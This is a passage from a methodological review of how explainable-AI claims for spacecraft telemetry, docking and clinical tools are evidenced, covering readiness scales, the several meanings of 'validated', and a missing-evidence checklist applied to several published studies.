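A third option is to leave the level open. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a maturity scale for AI agents that runs from 0 to 7. It rates 40 capabilities and records the strength of the evidence for each one separately. If the assessors can't check a requirement, the level is "undetermined", with a range of possible values. The team applied the scale to 30 public agents, using only their code and documentation. Twelve were undetermined and the other 18 reached level 1 or 2, because higher levels require evidence from actual runs.

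"Undetermined" seems the best label for a paper that doesn't state where its charts were tested. NASA's rating of zero makes more sense for someone who is about to rely on the result and needs a reason to do so.

The assessment of AI agents also shows how much a level can depend on what the assessor reads. When the language-model judges saw the same evidence twice, they gave 27 of the 30 agents the same level. When they saw different evidence about the same agent, only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same. RAIL may be sensitive in the same way, because its agents read another language model's summaries of the experiments. Naik and colleagues haven't yet validated their levels.

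### A mature detector with a new explainer

Suppose the wheel detector has run on live telemetry for three years, and the mission monitors it for drift and retrains it when necessary. The detector is at level 9 on the scale that RAIL uses. If the team now adds a SHAP chart, tests it on archived telemetry with real faults, and measures how often it points to the faulty wheel, the explainer is at level 5.

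If the paper presents "an explainable anomaly detection system for spacecraft operations", the explainer is essential to the claim:

ℓ = min(9, 5) = 5

With no caps below 5, the system as a whole is at level 5. SHAP's wide use elsewhere and the mission's plan to show operators the charts next year do not change this. But if the paper reports that the team never defined what a good chart would be, an assessor might treat this as a serious gap in the specification and cap the level at 4.

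If the paper claims only that the detector finds faults, the explainer isn't essential and the detector stays at level 9. Authors can avoid arguing over what is essential by reporting both levels, as in "detector 9, explainer 5". This is also more informative than a single 5, which could equally describe a system in which neither part had ever run on live telemetry.

The minimum can overstate a system's readiness when its mature parts have not been used together. If the detector and the charting software had each reached level 9 on different missions, the minimum would be 9, even though nobody had tested them together. RAIL's rule against inherited maturity should prevent this. NASA addresses the same problem by recommending that teams assess each model individually and then the combined system.

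A more basic limit is that readiness levels describe where a test took place, so a high level doesn't imply that the explanation is faithful. An unfaithful chart could appear on operators' screens for years in a well-monitored system. A faithfulness test on archived data is better evidence of whether the chart's bars match what the detector does than a year of live use without such a test.

### Where the data, the computer and the decision were

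"Tested in space" can describe the data, the computer or the action, and these are often in different places. Wang and colleagues keep them separate in their review. A model that learns on Earth from images taken aboard the International Space Station is different from a model that chooses what to observe aboard a spacecraft. In ESA's Analog-1 experiment, an astronaut on the station controlled a rover that was collecting rock samples on Earth.

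The review also distinguishes automation, which follows a defined procedure, possibly with feedback and branching, from scientific autonomy, where people delegate decisions about what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. A detector that raises an alarm above a fixed threshold counts as automation, even if it runs in orbit without supervision.

Different functions need different evidence:

- Interpreting data: known data provenance, a suitable test on held-out data, and a statement of uncertainty.
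- Making a decision: an explicit objective, evidence that changes the choice, and a meaningful baseline.
- Carrying out an action: a demonstration in a stated environment, with the human contribution made clear.
- Checking and recovering: checks on the physical state and the outcome, beyond the fact that an alarm cleared.

A typical paper on the wheel chart provides only the first kind. The last is easy to overlook. The wheel alarm may stop after the operator reduces the load, but this doesn't show that the bearing is healthy. Wang and colleagues describe an orbital experiment whose equipment recovered from interruptions and partly resumed its programme, but the researchers couldn't calculate how much product it had made because its records were incomplete and the volumes of liquid uncertain.

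A study can cover most of this in a short statement, such as this one for the wheel: "We tested the detector and the charts on a ground computer, using archived telemetry from one satellite. No operator saw the charts, and nobody acted on them."

### Four meanings of "validated"

In machine learning, developers usually train a model on one part of the data, adjust its settings on a second part and test it on a third. Many call the second part validation data, the term used in ESA's telemetry benchmark. Others use "validation" for the final test.

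*Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"* (2020) measured how often studies of deep learning for medical imaging use the word to mean tuning a model and how often they use it to mean testing one. Of 201 papers, 118 used it only for tuning, 74 only for testing, and 9 for both. A reader who takes "validation accuracy" to mean accuracy on new cases would therefore often be wrong. When the word refers to tuning, the reported figure is probably higher than the model's accuracy on new cases, because the developers chose the settings to suit the validation data.

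Engineers and clinicians use "validation" differently again. For NASA, validation determines how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended uses. *Digital pathology structure and deployment in Veneto*, a 2024 study of an Italian hospital network, defines it as the process of showing, before anyone uses digital slides for patient care, that they will perform as expected for their intended use and environment. The guidelines the study follows require at least 60 cases for each application and set a goal of 95% agreement between a pathologist's diagnoses from the digital image and from the glass slide.

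These differences can cause trouble when people from several fields work together. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) cites a multidisciplinary consensus which found that meanings differ substantially across communication science, machine learning, clinical and laboratory practice, regulation and business, with documented consequences for bringing new tools into clinics. A satellite project has a similar mix of people. A developer might report that the wheel detector "passed validation", meaning that its threshold worked on the tuning data, and a flight director might take this to mean that the detector is ready for use.

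Even a qualified term such as "causal validity" can have two meanings. Innani and colleagues use it to describe whether changing a highlighted feature changes the model's prediction. In CLIX-M, the clinical checklist by Brankovic and colleagues, it refers to whether an explainer can capture causes in the patient or only correlations. A chart for the wheel detector could have the first kind of validity without the second, because a sensor reading can trigger the alarm without causing the fault.

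It is safer to replace "validated" with a description of what the team did, such as "we chose the threshold on three months of telemetry and tested it on the following year".

### Words that invite overreading

Other words cause similar problems. For each word, the table compares the least evidence that could justify its use with the evidence a reader may assume. The entries are judgements, not survey results.

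| Word | Least evidence that could support it | What a reader may assume | Reviewer's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | The software ran on data from a real mission | Operators use it in their daily work | Who used it, for which decisions and for how long? |
| Real-time | It was fast on average on a desktop computer | Every result arrives before its deadline on the mission's hardware | What is the deadline, and how often did the software miss it? |
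| Onboard | The model is small enough for a flight processor | It ran on a satellite in orbit | On which processor did it run, where, and beside which other software? |
| Validated | The team tuned it on a separate part of the data | An independent test showed that it suits its purpose | Which claim did the team test, on which data and against which pass mark? |
| Flight-ready | A prototype ran on similar hardware in a laboratory | The mission has qualified it for flight | Who qualified it, and against which requirements? |
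| Mission-critical | It monitors a part that the mission needs | The mission depends on it, and the team developed it accordingly | What fails if the software fails? |
| Trustworthy | It comes with an explanation | It deserves the confidence that people place in it | Which property did the authors measure, and did users notice its errors? |

Language models can also overestimate readiness. One of the ten theses in the RAIL test involved an image-segmentation model hosted on a public web server. The agent that judged the evidence took this for an operational prototype and proposed level 7, although hosting a model publicly isn't the same as piloting it with real users. The final rating was level 4 only because another agent had found a gap that capped the rating.

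"Onboard" can describe where the software ran, where it is meant to run or where the data came from. Capelli and colleagues, for example, use "On-board" in their title but report no measurements of the computing resources needed. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) counts more than 300 finished or ongoing ESA studies of AI, but reports that the solutions in operation are mainly on the ground and that the first flight tests have been done. It would be reasonable to read "onboard" in a European paper from that period as an intention unless the paper names the spacecraft.

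Calling a wheel-fault detector "mission-critical" confuses the importance of the wheel with the importance of the software. If conventional limit checks would also catch a dangerous fault, the mission could continue without the detector. NASA sorts its software into classes that separate, for instance, systems for crewed spacecraft from mission support software, and the class determines which engineering requirements apply. Authors who know their software's class can state it instead of using the term "mission-critical".

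In experiments with clinicians, explanations often raised confidence without making people better at rejecting errors, which is the difference between the second and third columns for "trustworthy". An explanation isn't always a condition for approval. Innani and colleagues describe a panel of 37 experts on AI tools for cancer medicine who considered performance and generalisability essential but explainability only recommended.

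### What official guidance asks for beyond a paper

ESA, national space agencies and European industry develop common standards for space projects through ECSS. The ECSS machine learning handbook supports these standards but isn't one of them. ECSS says that developers can't yet verify and validate machine learning for critical applications against the standard requirements, because the software quality requirements suit deterministic control algorithms, not systems that learn. The handbook excludes Category A, the most critical class of software. According to the handbook, space agencies had no finished standards for qualifying AI, so each project had to define its own. If a paper says that a learned detector "meets ECSS requirements", reviewers should ask which ones, and what the project agreed for the rest.

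The handbook covers the system around the model as well as the model. It describes a "safety cage" of processes that run in parallel with the learned function and keep the system out of catastrophic states. In the wheel example, such a process might block a command to switch off a wheel if too few would remain to control the satellite, regardless of the detector's output or its chart. A project would have to test this protection with wrong alarms and wrong charts. Papers on explainers rarely need such tests unless they claim flight readiness.

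ECSS also distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, the version developers have adapted to the hardware it will run on. Researchers often test the trained model, although a project has to approve the inference model.

The handbook takes many of its definitions from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), including those for two kinds of explainability. The first is the information needed to make a model understandable. The second is understandable information for the user about how the system reached its results. A SHAP chart for each alarm provides only the second kind, so an engineer who has to approve the wheel detector would still need information about its design, training data and known failures.

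The handbook offers one numerical rule of thumb, for the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F₁ = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

It recommends seeking a score above 0.9 and discarding algorithms below 0.8, but stresses that the acceptable level depends on the application. The best algorithm on six channels of ESA's telemetry benchmark had a precision of 0.999 and a recall of 0.424, which gives an F1 score of about 0.60. A project following this rule would discard it, although a detector that finds 42% of events with almost no false alarms might be useful alongside existing checks. A pass mark based on the consequences of each error would therefore be better than this rule.

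NASA is more specific about who sets the pass mark. Under its simulation standard, which is mandatory only where a programme or project adopts it, the project defines the acceptance criteria and a designated technical authority approves them. The team must report the results to decision makers, along with any criteria it failed to meet, any assumptions it violated, any use outside the simulator's limits, and the qualifications of the people involved. For the highest level of technical review, independent reviewers must also reproduce the outcomes. Researchers writing a paper on the wheel chart can choose their own measure and threshold after seeing the data, and peer reviewers seldom rerun the test.

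## Missing evidence, and four studies read item by item

Readers who can't rerun a test have to rely on the authors' account, and the most important gap may be a test the authors never mention. The missing-evidence item is meant to expose such gaps. Authors or reviewers answer each question in the other six items in one of four ways: reported, not done, not applicable with a reason, or not known. The scheme is a proposal, and nobody has validated it. Three space studies illustrate its use, and an invented live trial shows what a fuller set of answers might look like.

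### The four answers

| Answer | When to use it | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | The authors give the information, whether or not the result is good | The claim can go as far as the result |
| Not done | The authors say that they didn't do it | The part of the claim that needs it has to go |
| Not applicable | The claim doesn't depend on it, and the authors explain why | The claim stands for as long as the reason holds |
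| Not known | The available documents don't settle the question | That part of the claim stays open |

Most items contain several questions, so one item can have several answers. For example, a study may report that its explainer fits on a flight processor but not whether its counterfactuals are physically possible.

Suppose a team trains a classifier on labelled wheel faults and wants to write: "Our onboard charts faithfully show operators why a wheel is failing." Its answers include these:

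- Reported: the charts ranked a planted cause first in 46 of 50 test windows.
- Not done: no operator used the charts.
- Not applicable: memory errors caused by radiation, because the software runs on the ground.
- Not known: how the wheel's manufacturer labelled the older faults.

The team has to remove "onboard" from its claim, because it left out radiation on the grounds that nothing runs on board. It also has to remove the mention of operators and replace "why a wheel is failing" with "which channel the classifier relied on", since the planted cause tested only that. The team can still write, "In 46 of 50 test windows on a ground computer, the charts gave the top rank to a channel that the classifier was known to use." The uncertain labels don't affect this sentence, but they would limit any claim about how many real faults the classifier finds.

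Authors usually know what they did, so they need "not known" mainly for gaps they inherited, such as the channel names that ESA withheld from its telemetry benchmark. Reviewers need it more often. If a paper doesn't mention a faithfulness test, the team may have skipped the test, left it out to meet a page limit or published it elsewhere. A reviewer who writes "not done" is guessing, and can often find out by asking the team.

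Authors cannot claim a result if the item is marked "not known" or "not done", so they gain nothing by leaving a gap unmentioned, whereas they can benefit from doing so under the RAIL readiness scale.

"Not applicable" is the easiest checklist answer to abuse. A good reason for giving it refers to the paper's claim, as in "we claim only that the explainer recovers planted causes". "We did not test with operators because this is a technical paper" is a poor reason if the abstract promises to help operators.

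### Why a limitations paragraph is not enough

A typical limitations paragraph might read, "We used synthetic faults, and future work will involve operators." This is true and useful, but readers must work out which sentences in the abstract no longer hold. Authors also choose which weaknesses to mention. With a fixed set of questions, they must also answer the awkward ones or leave a visible blank.

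Capelli and colleagues say in their introduction that the closing section will discuss current limitations and future work, but it discusses neither, apart from calling the results on bias "preliminary". Kotowski and colleagues list more limitations in their paper on ESA's assurance project: long computing times for explaining language models, a limited choice of methods and a shortage of real cases for calibrating one of their tools. But they don't mention whether they tested any of their explanations for faithfulness, and a reader could miss that omission.

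### Peepholes in a wheel detector

Capelli and colleagues built the detector that the wheel example is based on. Their explanation, which they call a peephole, is a short list of labels with probabilities rather than a bar chart. It is computed from the activity inside the autoencoder and might describe an alarm as "59% offset, 41% spike".

The program computes a peephole in three steps:

1. It reduces the activity to 50 numbers. The layer that produces the encoding multiplies its input by a matrix. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds the directions in the input that affect the layer's output most. If Q′ holds the top 50 directions and x is the layer's input with a 1 appended, the result is v = Q′ᵀx.
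2. It compares v with 50 clusters that the team fitted beforehand, and gives each cluster j a probability dⱼ that v belongs to it.
3. It translates clusters into labels. From windows with known disturbances, the team calculated the share Uᵢⱼ of windows in cluster j that had label i. The peephole is then p = U × d.

Suppose there are two clusters and two labels. In the first cluster, 80% of the windows were offsets and 20% were spikes, and in the second, 10% were offsets and 90% were spikes. If a new window belongs to the first cluster with 70% probability, the label "offset" gets 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.59.

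Capelli and colleagues avoided a second neural network for this because it would be another opaque model and might need too much computing power on board. A developer can inspect each step of their method. However, its labels always add up to 100% across only five types of disturbance: noise, offset, spike, step and an alteration of the signal's spectrum. The method has no "none of these" option, so it will label an unfamiliar fault as some mixture of the five.

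It's also doubtful whether a peephole explains the alarm. The alarm depends on the reconstruction error, but the peephole describes the encoding halfway through the network. Two different windows with the same encoding have the same reconstruction but can have different errors. A peephole is perhaps better understood as a description of the event. Capelli and colleagues don't report a test of how well it matches the anomaly score, so the answer for faithfulness is "not known".

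**Data and predictor.** The telemetry came from an ESA Earth-observation mission. The team used about 850,000 windows for training, 210,000 for validation and 120,000 for testing, but doesn't report the dates, the sampling interval or the order of the split. Neighbouring windows could therefore have ended up in different sets.

Each window has 16 time steps and 16 channels, or 256 values, and the encoding also has 256 values. An autoencoder usually reconstructs unfamiliar windows badly because it has to compress them. This one doesn't, so something else must stop it from copying every window, and the paper doesn't explain what.

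The detector nevertheless did well on synthetic faults. Its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a disturbed window gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one, was 1 in nine of ten tests. It was 0.97 in the other, where the team added offsets to a single wheel. AUC doesn't measure what share of the faults exceeded the alarm threshold.

The faults were also large. The team set the signal-to-noise ratio at 0 dB, which normally means the disturbance has as much energy as the signal. (The printed formula instead equates the energy of the signal before and after the disturbance, which can't be right for added noise.) Capelli and colleagues call this a challenging scenario, but a slowly wearing bearing would probably start with a much smaller change.

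The peepholes distinguished most types of disturbance when the disturbance affected all sixteen channels, although they partly confused spectral changes with noise and steps. They did less well when it affected only one wheel.

The team also checked whether the peepholes identified the correct wheel. The peepholes did this easily for spikes and noise, but for offsets, steps and spectral changes they were strongly biased towards the first of the four wheels.

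That result matters most to an operator, because a worn bearing raises the motor current and keeps it high, which looks like an offset or a step. If wheel 3 has a worn bearing, the peephole may well point to another wheel. The method located only two of the five anomaly types well, although the abstract presents it as able to identify and locate anomalies.

Capelli and colleagues attribute the bias to the autoencoder, but it could also come from the clusters or from the table that translates them into labels. One way to check would be to add up the reconstruction error for each wheel. If the faulty wheel has the largest error, the detector's output contains the information needed to locate the fault, and the peephole has lost it. The paper doesn't include this comparison.

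The team then tried the method on one real anomaly that experts had found in the test data. The peepholes suggested an offset or a step, which fits the telemetry. This result is encouraging, but one case can't establish a success rate, and the paper doesn't state whether the peepholes identified the right wheel.

**Physical constraints.** A rough estimate supports the claim that peepholes need little extra computing. The first step needs about a fifth of the multiplications of the layer it examines (50 / 256). Comparing 50 numbers with 50 clusters takes roughly 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 more, while the network uses each of its two million parameters at least once per window. The peephole also runs only after an alarm. The time, memory and energy it would need on a flight processor are unknown. It is also unclear how realistic the faults are, because the team disturbed the signals without using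 a model of the wheel, so some test windows may combine speeds, currents and temperatures that no wheel could produce.

The evidence shows that, on real telemetry with large synthetic disturbances, peepholes distinguished most types of disturbance when all channels were affected, but reliably identified the affected wheel only for spikes and noise. The study is a good demonstration of the method and, to its credit, includes the result about the first wheel, which developers could use to improve the detector. The paper's larger argument, that such explanations make onboard autonomy trustworthy, would need tests on real faults and with the people who depend on the labels.

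### ESA's assurance project

In a project at the European Space Operations Centre, Kotowski and colleagues instead added explanations and security checks to existing models. They produced two catalogues and four software tools.

The explainability catalogue sorts methods by four kinds of data (tables, images, text and time series) and four types of explanation, with separate sections for users, developers and researchers. The security catalogue describes nine risks, including over-reliance, which puts the user's decision at risk. But the paper reports no test of whether the tools reduce over-reliance.

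| Tool | Explanation | Evidence in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry anomalies | LIME and counterfactuals | Operations engineers reviewed explanations of controlled anomalies |
| Telemetry forecasting | Shapley values for stretches of time, before and after retraining | Test on ESA's telemetry benchmark, with one example shown |
| Ships in radar images | Six attribution methods | "Actionable insights" for ESA developers, without figures |
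| Summaries by language models | Source passages that influenced each point | One printed example |

The task is the best-reported item for the anomaly tool. Spacecraft operations managers get a short account for quick decisions. Operations engineers get a ranked list of affected telemetry parameters and a comparison with the expected signal. AI engineers can use the tool to investigate false alarms. The paper doesn't state how much time any of these users has or which actions they can choose from.

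The test was further from operational use than the list of users suggests. The anomalies came from the Controlled Anomalies Time Series dataset, and the detector came from a paper on mobile-network data. This is a reasonable way to check that the software works with a compatible model. But Kotowski and colleagues don't report how well the detector performed, how many engineers reviewed the explanations or what they concluded.

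The forecasting tool compares explanations before and after retraining to find signs of poisoned data. In the paper's example, the original model relied on the normal part of the signal, while the retrained one relied on abnormal peaks. As with the hidden patterns in ESA's competition, tampering and a harmless change can look alike. To tell them apart, the team would need to know how much explanations usually change after harmless retraining. Kotowski and colleagues say they lacked real-life scenarios to calibrate the tool, so calibration is clearly "not done". They can therefore claim that the tool displays changes that may indicate poisoning, but its rate of false alarms is unknown.

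The language-model tool shows the source passages most relevant to each point in a summary, three by default. In the printed example, the answer is that the Earth is the third planet from the Sun, has a magnetic field and supports life. The first two passages cover all of this. The third, with a relevance score of 0.40, is about how much of the Earth's surface is water, which the answer doesn't mention. This passage may have influenced the model, or the tool may have included it only to make up three. Deleting it and generating the answer again would help to show which explanation is right.

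The ship-detection tool needs the least additional evidence because its users are developers, who want to know, for example, why a model detects "ghost ships" that aren't there. If an attribution map had revealed the cause, and removing the cause had reduced ghost ships, that would have been good evidence without a further user study. Kotowski and colleagues report a successful test with ESA but don't describe a particular fault it uncovered.

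The part of the physical-constraints item about onboard power and memory is not applicable to the anomaly tool, because the tool runs on the ground. The other part does apply, because the tool shows engineers a counterfactual signal as an example of normal behaviour. Whether a spacecraft could produce that signal is "not known".

The evidence supports the claims that the team built two catalogues and four working tools in consultation with intended users, and that operations engineers reviewed explanations of controlled anomalies. Kotowski and colleagues acknowledge that AI for space operations is still at a low readiness level and that real examples were hard to find. They wanted to prepare for wider use of AI and to train people before deployment, and the lack of a controlled experiment is not a failure given that purpose. But they also call "tangible benefits for end users" the software's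 ultimate goal, and the paper contains no measurement of them.

### SAFEXPLAIN's docking demonstration

SAFEXPLAIN was a European research project on using machine learning in safety-critical cars, trains and spacecraft. It ran from 2022 to 2025 with six partners. One partner, AIKO, led the space case, in which one spacecraft approaches and docks with another. A neural network estimates the target's pose (its position and orientation) from camera images.

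AIODP's *Towards safely automating space mission operations* (2023), an article on Europe's AI-on-Demand Platform, explains that this is hard because the images are greyscale and usually low in resolution, the lighting varies, and the Earth or another object may be in the background. AIKO simulated the algorithms' inputs and outputs in software, which avoided buying expensive instruments and rebuilding complex subsystems.

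The answers for SAFEXPLAIN come from public summaries, so "not known" means only that the summaries don't contain the answer. CORDIS's *SAFE AND EXPLAINABLE CRITICAL EMBEDDED SYSTEMS BASED ON AI*, a page in the European Commission's database of research results, lists technical reports from the project that could fill some of the gaps. They cover the success criteria, the arguments for explainability and how the simulated interfaces might affect the software's behaviour.

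**What "explainable" means.** CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers the project up to March 2024, describes three checks on a prediction:

- whether the input differs from the training data, as when a dog appears in front of a system trained to recognise people;
- whether the model can make a reliable prediction for this input, even if the input looks familiar;
- whether the input contains enough information, which it may not if objects overlap.

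These checks would be valuable during docking, where glare could hide part of the target. They indicate how far to trust an estimated pose but don't show which parts of the image led to it, so they are closer to a confidence estimate than to an attribution or a counterfactual. The project can use "explainable" in this wider sense, but a reader who expects a heatmap of the target spacecraft would misunderstand the claim. The summaries also don't identify who would use the explanations during docking. It could be an operator, an engineer who has to approve the software, or another program on board.

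**The safety architecture.** insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) describes a small demonstrator with replaceable parts for inference, supervision and diagnostics. It is a July announcement from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which coordinated the project. In the demonstrator's docking version, the AI influences the decision but doesn't make it alone, which could prevent a wrong pose estimate from causing a collision. But if the supervising software stops an unsafe approach, the spacecraft is safer whether or not anybody receives an explanation. A successful docking test is therefore evidence for the architecture as a whole, and measuring the benefit of the explanations would need a separate test.

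AIKO's October 2025 post *SAFEXPLAIN* describes the final demonstration, a simulated docking approach shown live. The system ran on an NVIDIA Orin AGX, a compact computer common in robotics. The team introduced sensor noise, delayed images and deliberate changes to the model. According to AIKO, the diagnostics detected all of these anomalies while a safety module continuously assessed whether docking was feasible.

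The post omits the number of anomalies, the false-alarm rate and the error in the estimated pose. If the team introduced one anomaly of each kind, detecting all three would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29%, by the method used earlier for held-out faults. A diagnostic program that constantly raised an alarm would also have detected every anomaly.

AIKO concludes that "intelligent and explainable autonomy in space is a deployable reality". The post supports a narrower claim, that in a simulated approach on an embedded computer, the diagnostics detected the sensor noise, delayed images and model changes that the team introduced. That is a reasonable result for a demonstrator, but deployment would also require evidence about flight hardware, real images from orbit and how often each kind of error occurs.

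**An omission from the summaries is weak evidence that the work wasn't done.** The summaries contain no timing figures for the docking case, but the project's publications listed by CORDIS include work on estimating how long software can take in the worst case, so a reviewer who wrote "timing: not done" could easily be wrong. exida Development's *SAFEXPLAIN* (2025) catalogues test scenarios for the project's three fields, including aerospace. The final demonstration may have covered many of these scenarios or only a few.

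It is also unclear whether the docking system was independently assessed. The project description on CORDIS describes a planned assessment by external certification experts and experts from within the project. According to the periodic report, relevant organisations had assessed the project's safety lifecycle positively by March 2024. However, that lifecycle is a process for developing software, and the assessment came about a year and a half before the final docking demonstration, so it can't substitute for an independent assessment of the docking system itself.

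### A live trial for comparison

None of these accounts describes a test of explanations during live operations. The insulin experiment with clinicians came closer, but it wasn't live either because it reused the same cases.

A prospective trial would fix its plan in advance and then record decisions as people make them. The trial below is invented for comparison, which doesn't mean that no real one exists in spaceflight, medicine or any other field.

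An organization runs 30 satellites like the one in the wheel example. For a year, software randomly assigns each alarm to appear with or without a chart. Operators have ten minutes to decide whether to recommend retiring the wheel, and the software records their answer and how long they took. The team doesn't retrain the detector during the trial.

Even a trial of this size would include too few real faults to show whether the charts help operators to recognise them. At three real faults per satellite every two years, the fleet would have about 45 real faults in a year, and almost 16,000 false alarms. The team could measure quite precisely whether the charts help operators to dismiss false alarms. But detecting a rise from 84% to 90% for real faults alone would require 490 decisions per group, and the fleet would need nearly 22 years to supply them. The team would need a simulator to test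 this.

The random choice could also hide part of the benefit. An operator who has learned from the charts may read the plain telemetry better when no chart appears, which would make the two groups more alike. Assigning whole teams to one version for the year would reduce this problem, but having only a few teams would make it harder to separate the effect of the chart from differences between the teams.

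The table puts the invented trial beside the three space studies. For the ESA project, it covers only the telemetry anomaly tool.

| Item | Peepholes | ESA anomaly tool | SAFEXPLAIN docking | Live trial (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Reported: describe wheel alarms. Not known: user's decision and time | Reported: three groups of users. Not known: options and time | Reported: estimate pose for docking. Not known: who uses the explanation | Reported: operators, ten minutes, keep or retire a wheel |
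| Data provenance | Reported: real telemetry, synthetic faults. Not known: dates and order of split | Reported: named dataset. Not known: number of anomalies tested | Reported: greyscale images, simulated interfaces. Not known: source of training images | Reported: live telemetry from 30 satellites |
| Predictor | Reported: design and AUC. Not known: share of faults above threshold | Reported: named detector. Not known: performance | Reported: image-based network. Not known: pose error | Reported: fixed version and its alarm rates |
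| Explainer | Reported: method, settings, recovery of type and wheel. Not known: faithfulness | Reported: methods. Not known: settings and faithfulness | Reported: checks on inputs and predictions. Not known: their false-alarm rate | Reported: settings and a planted-cause test |
| Physical constraints | Not known: time, energy, realism of faults | Not applicable: onboard limits, because it runs on the ground. Not known: realism of counterfactuals | Reported: embedded computer. Not known: timing and power | Not applicable: onboard limits, because charts run on the ground. Reported: delay before each chart |
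| Validation setting | Reported: archived telemetry, one real anomaly. Not known: any test with operators | Reported: review by engineers. Not known: how many, and their verdict | Reported: simulated approach with injected anomalies. Not known: number of runs | Reported: live shifts, charts shown at random |
| Missing evidence | Locating lasting faults in the right wheel | Effect on engineers' decisions | Error rates, and what the explanations add | Effect on recognising real faults |

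Some gaps would be much easier to fill than others. Capelli and colleagues could probably supply the dates, the sampling interval and the order of the split in two sentences. Kotowski and colleagues could probably add the number of engineers who reviewed the explanations just as easily. Measuring whether either system improves decisions would require a new experiment.

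## Whether checklists change what is reported

A checklist might make a paper more complete, improve the research itself, or help reviewers judge the paper more accurately, but one of these benefits doesn't guarantee the others. If a journal had given Capelli and colleagues a checklist, they might have added the dates of their telemetry before publication. A question about data splits might prompt a team to hold out whole anomalies. A checklist might also help reviewers notice that no operator saw the charts.

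### Evidence from other fields

The strongest test comes from animal research, where the ARRIVE guidelines list what a paper on an animal experiment should report. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) describes IICARus, a trial at the journal PLOS ONE that randomly assigned 1,689 submitted manuscripts either to the usual procedure or to a request that the authors complete an ARRIVE checklist. Trained assessors compared the accepted papers with the guidelines. No paper in either group complied fully. The checklist group did better on only one sub-item, the description of the animals' housing and care, which 74.1% of its papers included, compared with 52.1% under the usual procedure.

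Full compliance is a harsh measure. *Quality of interventional animal experiments in Chinese journals* counts 39 sub-items in the guidelines. If a paper had an independent 90% chance of reporting each one, only 0.9³⁹, or 1.6%, of papers would report them all. But the checklist also did little to improve the reporting of individual sub-items. The one that improved is easy to add late, since authors can look up the size of a cage on the day they submit. They can't go back and randomise the animals. In a paper on the wheel detector, authors could likewise add the software version at submission, but not a test with operators.

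The evidence on CONSORT, the guideline for clinical trials, is more favourable but less rigorous. A 2012 Cochrane review by Turner, Shamseer and colleagues combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT did better on 25 of 27 measures of reporting, and five of those differences were statistically significant. However, journals were not randomly assigned to endorse CONSORT, and those that did may have stricter editors anyway.

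*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2021) describes a checklist that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS introduced in 2019. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% the year before to about 75%. The conference introduced a policy encouraging authors to share code at the same time, so the increase cannot be attributed to the checklist alone. About a third of reviewers said the checklist answers helped them, but this measures their opinion, not the accuracy of their reviews.

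Recent reviews of explainability studies show how much reporting could improve, although they did not test a checklist. *A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods for speech-based cognitive decline* (Shankar, Goh and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 studies that used AI to detect dementia or milder impairment from speech. Only three stated how often their transcription software got words wrong, and the error rates were 31–34%. Only five gave the participants' level of education. Both omissions affect the explanations. If a chart attributes a prediction to a small vocabulary, the cause might be the disease, a short education or a poor transcript.

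Some gaps are in the research itself, not only in the reporting. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* (Barki, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 69 cancer studies, 87% of which lacked a rigorous assessment of their explanations. A checklist can make such a team write "not done", but the explanations would still be untested.

Measured improvement also depends on how assessors score the items. The study of Chinese journals counted an item as reported if a paper covered any part of it. *Preclinical research in paclitaxel-induced neuropathic pain* gave 1.1 points for a complete item, 0.5 for a partial one and nothing for a missing one. Suppose a paper has to report ten items with four parts each and covers one part of each. It scores 10 out of 10 by the lenient method and 5 out of 11 (45%) by the graded one, although it has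 reported only a quarter of the parts. A journal could therefore show a large improvement by persuading authors to write one sentence per item.

### A self-assessment that readers can check

CLIX-M, the clinical checklist by Brankovic and colleagues, is too new for a trial of this kind, but two 2026 papers show how authors use it.

*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps doctors tell apart rare diseases with similar symptoms. A language model writes the answer using a database of facts from published research, and tags statements with the ID numbers of papers in PubMed, a medical literature database. These citations serve as the system's explanation. The supplement includes a rating of the paper against the CLIX-M checklist, with twelve of the fourteen items marked "fully addressed" and the other two, causal validity and bias,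 partly addressed. The team names no outside rater.

The rating helpfully cites the relevant part of the paper for each answer. Checking these references shows that several answers are weaker than they look.

- **Consistency.** The evidence is that the team set the language model's temperature, which controls its randomness, to zero, and that raters agreed with each other. Agreement between raters doesn't show that the system would give the same explanation twice. Elsewhere in the supplement, Ahmed and colleagues warn that the model they used can change borderline answers even at temperature zero.
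- **Robustness.** In CLIX-M, this item is about combining several explainers. The rating counts the panels of clinicians and language models that scored the output, who explained nothing. It also cites the use of several models to extract facts for the database, which is closer to the point.
- **Limitations.** The rating refers to a limitations paragraph that mentions the missing tests for bias and causation. The paper's discussion of its limits mentions neither, so readers have to find them in the notes to the rating.

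None of this shows that the system is bad. The team tested it more thoroughly than most by having three neurologists score outputs that didn't name it. But the neurologists were co-authors and could probably recognise the system from its citations.

### A claim of clinical plausibility

In *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, Rotbei, Matías Soler and colleagues (2026) trained models on data from diabetes patients in 11 Spanish emergency departments to predict whether a patient had low or high blood sugar. They explained the models with SHAP and other methods. According to the paper, a structured review by practising clinicians and a literature search satisfied "the CLIX-M requirement for clinical plausibility".

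CLIX-M has no item with that name, and the nearest is coherence, which calls for users' ratings. Rotbei and colleagues don't report in the main text how many clinicians took part, what they were asked or how they answered. The team did its own mapping to CLIX-M.

The literature search was also a weak test. The models associated a high white-cell count with low blood sugar. Some of the studies cited in support link white cells to the body's response to low blood sugar, but others link high counts to dangerously high blood sugar, so the team could have called a link with either low or high blood sugar plausible. Rotbei and colleagues also conclude that the patterns reflect "mechanistic clinical relationships", yet they caution in the discussion that their methods don't establish causes.

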